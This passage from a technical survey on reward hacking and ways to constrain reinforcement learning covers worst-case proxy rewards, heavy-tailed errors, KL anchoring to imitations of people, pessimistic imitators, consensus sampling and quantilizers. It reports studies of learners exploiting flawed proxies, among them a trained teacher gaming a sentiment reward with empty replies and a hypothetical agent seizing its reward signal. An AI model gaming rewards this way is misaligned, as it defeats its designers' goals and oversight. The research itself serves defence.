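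That tolerance is useful because the researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. The choice of strength mattered more in other tasks. In traffic, the score fell to −54 with an occupancy chi-squared penalty at a quarter of the best strength. In glucose control, the strongest such penalty gave −113, well below the reference policy. In theory, a learner that maximises the penalised objective exactly cannot do worse than the reference policy, so this failure must come from the approximations or imperfect training.

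### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO still trains on one proxy reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is ρ, and train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

The worst reward has a simple form. In standardised units, any such reward is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a second part that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. A policy with a proxy gain of G gets ρG from the first part. Gaining G in the proxy requires a chi-squared divergence of at least G², and the second part can exploit only what is left over. The lowest possible gain is therefore

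ρG − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − G²)

This is the exact worst case, whereas the earlier inequality can be far too pessimistic. In the three-reply example, for the policy that produced the exploit 56% of the time, the earlier inequality guarantees only that the true reward is at least −11.2. The new formula gives −5.24, which is the actual value. Maximising the new formula improves the true reward only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76.

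In experiments on the same five tasks, the new method greatly improved the worst-case scores, which Liu and colleagues measure in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy. The score rose from −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic and from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose control. But the reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward in the set, so a designer who cared only about the worst case should have kept it. Training fell well short of the theory, in which an exact solution never scores below zero because the learner can always copy the reference policy.

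The true rewards were mixed. Glucose is again in thousands, and the traffic scores are on a different scale from those above.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO with a better-trained classifier | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | not run | 7.96 |
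| Worst-case method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

The worst-case method earned less than ORPO on three tasks and more on two. On those two, ORPO did almost as well once the researchers trained its classifier more thoroughly, so better classifier training probably explains most of the worst-case method's gain. But the comparison favours ORPO in one respect, because the researchers chose its penalty strength using the true reward and chose ρ for their own method without it.

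In traffic, the better-trained classifier also halved the time that ORPO's learner spent in situations the reference policy never visited, where neither guarantee applies. The worst-case learner spent no measurable time in such situations.

Designers can narrow the set of possible rewards if they know what the true reward depends on. In a second version of the method, every reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Among rewards of this kind, the learner improved on the reference policy even in the worst case, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. Both gains became small losses when the true reward included a feature the designers had left out. The worst-case weights can also help designers find faults in the proxy. In traffic, the largest weight usually fell on the gap between cars, which suggests checking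 that part of the proxy first.

The main practical difficulty is choosing ρ. With the general version of the method, seven of the nine values tested in traffic gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, as did six of nine in the pandemic task and six of nine in glucose control. Low values should make the learner more cautious, but in glucose control the lowest value tested more than doubled the reference policy's losses.

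Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, then using the lower end of the confidence interval. If 100 independent samples give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.34 to 0.63. But a sample can easily miss the behaviour that matters. In the three-reply example, 100 replies from the reference policy have a 90% chance of containing no exploit. In that case the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on the sample, so the estimate of ρ is 1 instead of 0.40 and the recommended penalty is zero. A designer who suspects a rare exploit should look for it deliberately and include it at its estimated frequency.

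### When extreme errors are not rare enough

The rare-event limits describe how often an exploit can happen, but the learner's incentive also depends on how much proxy reward the exploit yields. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a learner can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Insurance losses and financial returns are examples.

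The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of a proxy reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. It leaves the relative probabilities above the threshold unchanged, and does the same below it. Each reward above the threshold is worth at least t, so the average proxy reward rises by roughly c or more. When t is large, the KL divergence is about

(c/t)·ln[(c/t)/q(t)]

where q(t) is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

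If q(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10, rewards above t average 1.5t, so the learner gains about 15 in every row of this table.

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the learner | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

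If the extra proxy reward is all error, the true reward stays at the reference policy's level, however high the proxy reward rises. Measuring KL divergence between occupancy measures would not help, because the weakness comes from the logarithm.

A chi-squared penalty blocks this example, since a policy's gain is at most √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. But this protection requires a finite standard deviation. If q(t) were 1/t^1.5, the standard deviation would be infinite and the chi-squared divergence of the same construction would be about 100/√t, which also shrinks to zero as t grows.

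Light-tailed errors behave differently. For a normally distributed proxy reward, the gain is at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, so a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward indefinitely.

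The researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 replies from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random strings were also normally distributed. The researchers then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average, and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

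These results suggest that heavy tails were not a practical problem for the two models. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence that its error is light-tailed. A learner that explores by sampling would also be unlikely to find a reply with probability 10⁻¹⁸, even if one existed.

Light tails don't prevent reward hacking when the error depends on the quality of the reply. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall as their models drifted, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the likely reason. In one of their examples, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for replies more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest proxy scores come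 almost entirely from mediocre replies with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality of the selected replies back to zero.

The simplest remedy for heavy tails is to bound the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the gain is at most √(KL/2), so the 0.0003 nats in the last row of the table would allow a gain of at most about 0.01 instead of 15. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. The bound has to apply to each reward separately. If designers bound only the average, the learner can reach the limit with a few extreme errors and keep the penalty small by behaving like the reference policy the rest of the time.

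Bounding the proxy reward does harm when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system whose reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed amount has no reason to avoid losing much more. Bounding the proxy also doesn't limit the damage an exploit causes, as in the three-reply example, where the proxy reward never exceeds 2.

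## When the reference is a learned imitation of trusted people

The measures in the previous section all treat the reference policy's probabilities as the standard. In practice, the reference policy is often a model trained to predict what trusted people would do, and the designer wants the learner to stay close to the people themselves. A learner can stay very close to such a model while doing things the people would never do.

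### Covering what people do and excluding what they don't

Let τ be the policy of the people, who are trusted only to avoid the harm in question and may make other mistakes. Engineers train the imitation π₀ on the people's recorded actions, with a penalty of ln(1/π₀(a)) for each recorded action a. This minimises KL(τ‖π₀), which averages over the people's actions, but safety depends on KL(π‖τ), which averages over the actions of the learner's policy π.

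Suppose people take an action 1% of the time, and the imitation gives it a probability of one in a million. KL(τ‖π₀) is then 0.082 nats per decision. If people take the action one time in a million and the imitation gives it 1%, the divergence is only 0.010 nats. It is still only 0.010 if people never take the action, but it is infinite if the imitation gives zero probability to something people do. Training therefore pushes the imitation to cover what people do, but only weakly pushes it to exclude what they would not do.

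*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with coins. The trusted people's coin never lands heads, but the imitation's coin does 0.5% of the time, and the learner copies the imitation exactly.

- From the people to the imitation, KL(τ‖π₀) is 0.005 nats.
- From the learner to the imitation, KL(π‖π₀) is zero.
- From the learner to the people, KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the learner sometimes does something that the people never do.

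Lowering the probability that the imitation's coin lands heads does not help unless that probability reaches zero. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Small divergences from one distribution to a second and from the second to a third therefore do not limit the divergence from the first to the third.

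The gap is also large in less extreme cases. If the people take the harmful action with probability one in a million, the imitation with probability 1% and the learner with probability 10%, the learner is 0.14 nats from the imitation but 1.06 nats from the people.

### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

More data does not fully remove the imitation's excess probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal predictor keeps some of it in new situations, and that a learner can exploit it with only a small penalty.

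The ideal predictor uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be producing the people's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. Programs gain weight when they predict well, and the final prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

For any program that has predicted the people well so far, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximises the proxy reward. Both programs have made the same predictions about all the data, so the data cannot change their relative weight. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The extra bits describe the event, the reward and a search for actions that earn a high reward.

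After the event, the predictor puts roughly 2^(−Δ) of its weight on maximising reward. A learner that then maximises reward has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about Δ·ln 2 nats, or 21 nats if the twin needs 30 extra bits. This limit covers the rest of the learner's run, because most of the divergence comes at the moment of switching.

For example, suppose the learner never speaks. Suppose also that an imitation of a teacher gives 99.9% of its weight to a normal teacher, who stays silent in 1% of replies, and 0.1% to a teacher who has permanently stopped talking.

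| Reply | Imitation's probability of silence | KL cost (nats) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 | 4.51 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 2.30 | 6.81 |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.09 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Each silent reply is evidence for the silent teacher, so the imitation soon assigns a high probability to silence. The total never exceeds ln(1000), or 6.91 nats, however long the conversation lasts. If the imitation had included only the normal teacher, the total would have reached 461 nats after a hundred silent replies.

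The limit in the theorem does not depend on how much the predictor has learned about the people, or on how safe those people are. More data can make unprecedented events more complicated to describe, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

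The result matters for safety when earning nearly all of a flawed proxy reward would be harmful and the learner is capable enough to find out how to earn it. The main example is an agent that could take control of its own reward signal. The trusted people might never do that, but a careful predictor of their behaviour could not rule it out, and the program for it is short because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction.

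Changing the measure of distance helps only partly. A limit on total variation would be worse than a KL limit, because it lets the learner raise the probability of a harmful action from zero even when the imitation is perfect. Using chi-squared divergence would penalize the switch to silence much more heavily, with a divergence of 999, but it would penalize rare good behaviour just as heavily.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

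To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model that is now several generations old. The original Mixtral, which had learned to predict human text, was the reference policy. It also played a student, while a copy that they trained with reinforcement learning played the teacher. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

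They first tried the usual fixed penalty, but could not find a suitable strength. A weak penalty had no effect once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented learning. They therefore designed a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

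The teachers learned to send empty replies. A student who replies with nothing sounds neutral, which earns 0.5, and empty replies are so short that many more of them fit into a conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it on the first few replies and could then stay silent while using almost no more. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing, and the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

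Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat teacher | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat teacher | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats can make an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 almost certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who needs reassurance. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the imitation of them. Their judgement is plausible, but they did not measure it.

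With the same total budget, the 10-nat teachers gave empty replies about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat teachers gave them more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays low, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that engineers track the total instead.

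The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a learner can redirect an imitation towards simple behaviour for only a small penalty. But silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward, so the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is easy to describe because it maximises reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal predictor, which no computer could run exactly. The experiment was small, and the harm was mild; at worst, the teacher seemed condescending.

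### Does imitation generalise worse than reward?

The theory assumes that the learner can still find high reward in situations where the imitation has become unreliable. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, questioned this. The commenter argued that if past rewards are a good guide to what will earn reward in a new situation, past behaviour is probably a good guide to what is normal there. Another commenter replied that reward generalises further than behaviour. For example, a person might happily reward an AI for curing malaria, even if the cure involved steps no person would have taken.

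The malaria example is a good argument that reward can be useful where imitation is not, but it also shows what we would lose by anchoring to people. The first commenter's point is plausible on average, but the learner searches for actions with a high proxy reward and a low penalty, so it tends to find the situations where the reward and the imitation are both wrong. Another commenter compared this with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make an accurate classifier fail. Testing the imitation on ordinary human behaviour would not reveal how many such errors it contains.

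The penalty may also apply at the wrong scale. In a comment on *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base*, one reader argued that the penalty keeps each sentence natural but hardly constrains a model's long-term plans. A model could then write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to an obvious reward hack. This is consistent with the silence example, where continuing a strategy adds almost nothing to the penalty once the learner has begun it.

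### Taking the lowest credible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator with a deliberate error in the safe direction. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of credible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it:

ν(a) = the minimum of m(a) over all credible models m

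These minimums usually add up to less than one, because the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose the action.

Cohen and colleagues propose using ν as the reference policy. If the people's policy τ is one of the credible models, a two-line proof shows that staying near ν is at least as strict as staying near the people:

ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action a

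so KL(π‖ν) = E[ln(π(a)/ν(a))] ≥ E[ln(π(a)/τ(a))] = KL(π‖τ)

Both averages are over the learner's actions, so a learner within 5 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 5 nats of the people. This was not true of the ordinary imitation.

Suppose there are three credible models with equal weight, and they give a harmful action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.02.

| | Action A | Action B | Harmful action | Ask for help |
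|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 | |
| Model 3 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.333 | 0.007 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose the harmful action earns 1 more proxy reward than A or B, and β is 0.2. This multiplies the harmful action's odds by 148. With the average as the reference policy, the learner takes the harmful action 51% of the time. With the pessimistic imitator, it never takes that action, because the penalty would be infinite. If model 1 is correct, the people never take it either, so a penalty for departing from the people's own policy would have prevented the serious harm that the average allows.

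The guarantee depends on keeping the correct model. If the imitator discarded model 1, the lowest probability of harm would be 0.001, and a learner that never asked for help would take the harmful action 14% of the time. To avoid this, the imitator keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. The correct model stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its starting weight. For 95% confidence and a starting weight of one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million. Such a low α can keep many models in the set, and each additional model can only lower the minimums and increase the number of questions.

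Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator on an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves once there is strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow that client's preferences. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

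They also prove that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step is finite, however long the imitator runs. Questions therefore become rare, but their total number can still grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of steps. Over millions of steps, someone might have to answer tens of thousands of questions.

This safety has other drawbacks. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior could limit a system that might otherwise greatly surpass people. If the credible models share no actions, every action has an infinite penalty, so the learner must be allowed to decline to act. Small disagreements also accumulate over a long reply. If the minimums sum to 0.99 for each token, the pessimistic imitator has less than a 1% chance of completing a 500-token reply without asking for help.

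The main obstacle is computation. The theory requires a weight for every model in a class large enough to contain the trusted people's policy, while a language model gives only one set of predictions. Engineers could train several networks and take the minimum of their predictions, but networks with similar architectures and data may make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong evidence that the networks cover every credible explanation of the people's behaviour.

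### Consensus between existing models

The closest practical approximation so far is probably the algorithm that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed for combining language or image models. In its strictest form, it works as follows:

1. Choose one of the models at random and draw a reply from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to this reply.
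3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the lowest of these values divided by their average.
4. If the reply is rejected, start again, and give no reply after R failed attempts.

When R is 1, the algorithm gives each reply with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, as the pessimistic imitator does. In the three-model example, it would then abstain 10% of the time. When R is 3, it would abstain 0.1% of the time and still never take the harmful action.

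In general, the probability of harm is at most R times that of the safest model, even if nobody knows which model is safest or can recognise a harmful reply. This requires only that one model be safe, whereas the pessimistic imitator needs a model that matches the people exactly. An attacker would have to plant a hidden vulnerability in every model, but a single hostile model can make the algorithm abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a less strict version, which compares the result with the average risk of the s safest models and abstains less often.

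The guarantee does not cover usefulness, and Kalai and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which even harmless language models overlapped very little. Two good models can phrase the same answer differently, so the algorithm may reject both. Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic distributions and image generation, so its value for long written replies is uncertain. Prompts that bypass safety training often work on many models, and when they do, agreement between models is no evidence of safety.

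*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can greatly weaken consensus sampling. It proposes tracking how often the algorithm accepts replies and excluding models identified as unsafe for a particular task. The original limit on harm already allows for hostile models, so an attack should not exceed that limit as long as enough models are safe. However, an attack could still raise the risk towards the limit or cause more abstentions.

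Limiting how often an imitator may stop instead of acting can force it to act in unfamiliar situations, as a proof in *Learning When to Stop* (2026) shows. Suppose its training covers 1,000 equally common situations, but it later meets only 100 of them. If it may stop in at most 1% of cases under the training conditions, it must act in at least 90% of cases under the new ones, even if it has seen too few examples of these situations to know what people would do. A designer therefore can't choose an acceptable rate of stopping from the training conditions alone.

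### Sampling from the best part of the reference

A quantilizer limits optimisation without needing several models or a person to ask. It ranks actions by estimated reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she showed that sampling from the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, and sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

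The proof is short. An action in the top fraction has its probability multiplied by 1/q, and every other action has its probability reduced to zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q)·(expected harm of the reference policy)

This guarantee holds even if the designer can't say what the harm is. A policy that raised any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q would lose the guarantee, because all the harm might come from that action. The quantilizer raises the probabilities of the actions with the highest proxy reward as far as this limit allows, so it has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same guarantee.

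In the three-reply example from the earlier sections, the reference policy assigns the exploit a probability of 0.001 and the good reply 0.099. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer produces the exploit 1% of the time and the good reply 99%. The true reward is 0.89, higher than the 0.76 from the correlation-based methods. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer produces the exploit 10% of the time and the true reward falls to −0.1, so the result depends strongly on q.

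It also depends on an accurate estimate of the reference policy's harm. Suppose a designer will accept a 1% chance of harm, believes that the reference policy does harm 0.1% of the time, and therefore sets q to 0.1. If the reference policy actually does harm 1% of the time, the limit rises to 10%.

| Fraction q | Limit if the reference does harm 0.1% of the time | Limit if it does harm 1% of the time |
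|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% |

To return to a 1% chance of harm, the designer would have to set q to 1, which means no optimisation. In the three-reply example, raising the exploit's original probability to 0.01 at the good reply's expense gives the quantilizer a true reward of −0.1 at q = 0.1. This is reward hacking, because the reference policy now earns more, at 0.17. A KL budget of one nat is less sensitive to the same mistake. Its limit on the chance of harm rises only from 22% to 36%, but 22% was already far too high.

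Learned imitations make such underestimates likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggests sampling from a language model trained to imitate people, and notes that the guarantee then requires the model to predict the safe distribution correctly. If people never take a harmful action but the model gives it a probability of 0.7%, as the average in the three-model example does, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can take it 7% of the time.

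A pessimistic imitator would fix this. It never overestimates the probability that people take an action, so multiplying its estimate by 1/q gives at most 1/q times the true probability. The designer would still need a workable version of the imitator and someone to answer its queries.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee even when the reference policy is accurate. Suppose harm requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a probability of 0.1 under the reference policy. The reference policy would complete the sequence once in ten billion attempts on average, but a quantilizer that samples separately from the top 10% at each step could complete it every time. Ranking whole sequences would again limit the probability of harm to ten times the reference policy's, but it would require far more computation. If each action does harm separately, the total stays within 1/q times the reference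 policy's.

The guarantee also helps little if ordinary actions have large good and bad effects that nearly cancel out. A quantilizer could increase the harm tenfold without increasing the benefit. *When to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when actions may be much worse than they appear but not much better. If actions may hide large benefits as well as large harms, only plain imitation is sure to preserve the balance between them.

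Best-of-N sampling is a common way to approximate a quantilizer. It draws N replies from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. No reply becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the model, so best-of-10 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.1. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds pessimism to this method by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reply's estimated reward. This addresses errors in the reward but does not change the reference policy's probabilities.

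Quantilizing can't supply abilities that the imitation lacks. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person would. Its imitation of a person usually fails to solve the puzzle, so a quantilizer built on that imitation is likely to fail too. Finding a reply in the top 0.1% also takes about a thousand attempts. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that developers might do better to train a larger model than to draw so many samples. It adds that rarer samples are more capable but also more likely to imitate someone dangerous. One commenter there considered this trade-off less important than the risk that the training data were unsafe from the start. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise predicts that limiting optimisation would reduce performance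 too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure.

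## Detecting bias from the reference, then loosening or replacing it

A wrong reference policy, a flawed reward, or too little data can hold a learner back. An engineer has to find out which is at fault, because loosening the anchoring to the reference policy helps if that policy is wrong but can do harm if the reward is flawed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this dilemma for KL penalties. A learner kept close to a poor reference policy earns little true reward, but lowering the penalty strength β lets it exploit errors in the proxy reward.

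### Four tests

Suppose learning stalls while the penalty stays high. A quick calculation shows whether the penalty is responsible. By the derivation of the reweighting formula, a learner that has reached the best penalised policy has the same value of

r(a) − β·ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

for every action. In the three-reply example at β = 1, the value is 0.319 for all three replies. An engineer can calculate it for a few dozen replies to one prompt. If the values roughly agree, the learner has gone as far as the penalty allows. If they differ widely, it has not finished learning, and the engineer should try more data or training first.

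If they agree, the engineer halves β, continues from the same checkpoint with several random seeds, and has people or a reliable judge score a sample of the results. In the three-reply example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the proxy reward from 0.37 to 0.52 but lowers the true reward, so the problem is the proxy reward. If the exploit did not exist and the good reply had a probability of 0.1, both rewards would rise from 0.36 to 0.48. The proxy reward rises by a similar amount in both cases, so the engineer needs the true reward to tell them apart.

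A learner may also fail because it never tries the actions it needs. To check for this, the engineer collects good solutions from people or a stronger model, scores them with the proxy reward, and counts how often the reference policy produces anything equivalent. To detect an action of probability p with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 3/p samples, or 3,000 for an action that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

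Designers who know their reference policy's faults can write test situations for each fault before training, then measure how often the learner repeats it at several values of β. Some faults don't affect the reward. At every β, the learner's odds of choosing such a fault over an equally rewarded alternative match the reference policy's, so only changing the reward or the reference policy will remove it.

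The most direct test for bias is to replace the reference policy with one that differs in a known way, keeping the reward and data the same. The learner usually starts as a copy of its reference policy, so the engineer should keep the starting model fixed and replace only the policy in the penalty. In the SOOPER experiment with reference policies of three degrees of caution, the learner reached near-optimal performance from every one, which suggests that none biased the final result much.

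| Test | Wrong reference policy | Flawed reward | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve β | Proxy and true reward both rise | Proxy reward rises, true reward falls | Results vary widely between seeds |
| Look for good actions | The proxy scores them highly, but the reference policy almost never takes them | The proxy scores them below worse actions | The reference policy takes them, but few appear in the training data |
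| Track a known fault as β falls | The fault becomes rarer | The fault becomes more common | No consistent trend |
| Swap the reference policy | The faults change with it | The same faults appear with both | Seeds differ as much as reference policies do |

More than one cause can be present, so an engineer should expect mixed results and repeat the tests after each repair.

### Reference policies that are overconfident away from their data

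A reference policy fitted to demonstrations can be most confident where it has the least evidence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that output an average action and a variance for each situation, and that are trained to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The demonstrations do not determine the variance in situations they don't cover, and the paper found that it collapsed towards zero there.

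For a normally distributed reference policy with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the penalty pulls an action a towards the mean with a force of

β·(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

If the learner steers 2 degrees away from the mean, the force is 2β when σ₀ is 1 degree and 200β when σ₀ is 0.1 degrees. The force is therefore strongest in unfamiliar situations, where the reference policy's average action is little more than a guess. The large gradients also make training unstable.

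To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, kept its average actions fixed, and lowered its variance from 0.01 to 0.001. The penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and the learner's returns fell or became unstable.

They fixed this by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows as a situation becomes less like any in its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave every reference policy the same average actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. With variances from neural networks, including groups of networks, the learner never succeeded more than about 20% of the time and later got worse. With the Gaussian process's variance, its success rate reached nearly 100%.

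Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. The networks already had a minimum of about 0.01, which limits the pull but does not weaken it in unfamiliar situations. The Gaussian process is slower. With 1,000 recorded steps, each training epoch takes 16 seconds instead of 12, and with 15,000 it takes 47 instead of 12. The researchers measured returns and success in simulation, but not accidents during learning.

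An engineer can check for this fault before training by comparing the reference policy's variance in recorded situations with its variance far from them, where it should be higher.

### Does the penalty preserve variety?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that a KL penalty often fails to preserve the variety of the reference policy's behaviour, even when training works perfectly. At every β, the reweighting formula keeps the odds between two equally rewarded answers the same as under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by one method 10% of the time and by another 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fails. With a weak penalty, the learner will use the first method 99% of the time. If the rewards differ, the odds can change much more. At a β of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 multiplies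 them by about 22,000.

GX-Chen and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for good answers that are rare under the reference policy. A bonus of β·ln(100) would make the two methods equally common. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, such bonuses increased variety without lowering quality. The method needs a trustworthy reward, because the bonus could also make a rare exploit more common if the proxy scores it as a good answer.

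*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward, with or without a penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. If β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs the distance from the reference policy, so training favours narrow policies that are almost always valid.

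Researchers also disagree about the direction of the KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models lost variety with no penalty and with the usual one, which averages over the learner's actions, but kept several styles of solution when the penalty averaged over the reference policy's actions. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction does not guarantee variety either, because it changes which policy is best.

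The variety of the reference policy's outputs also matters. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a KL penalty (β = 0.3) with replay, which keeps retraining the model on correct solutions it found earlier. The model had half a billion parameters.

| | Diversity score | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meal planning, KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
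| Meal planning, replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| Mathematics, KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| Mathematics, replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The starting model had a diversity score of 0.91 on meal planning, so the penalty had a good target there. In mathematics, the penalty preserved a little more variety than replay but prevented most of the learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that a penalty preserves useful variety if the starting model is capable but hinders learning if that model is weak.

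### Can learning go beyond the starting model?

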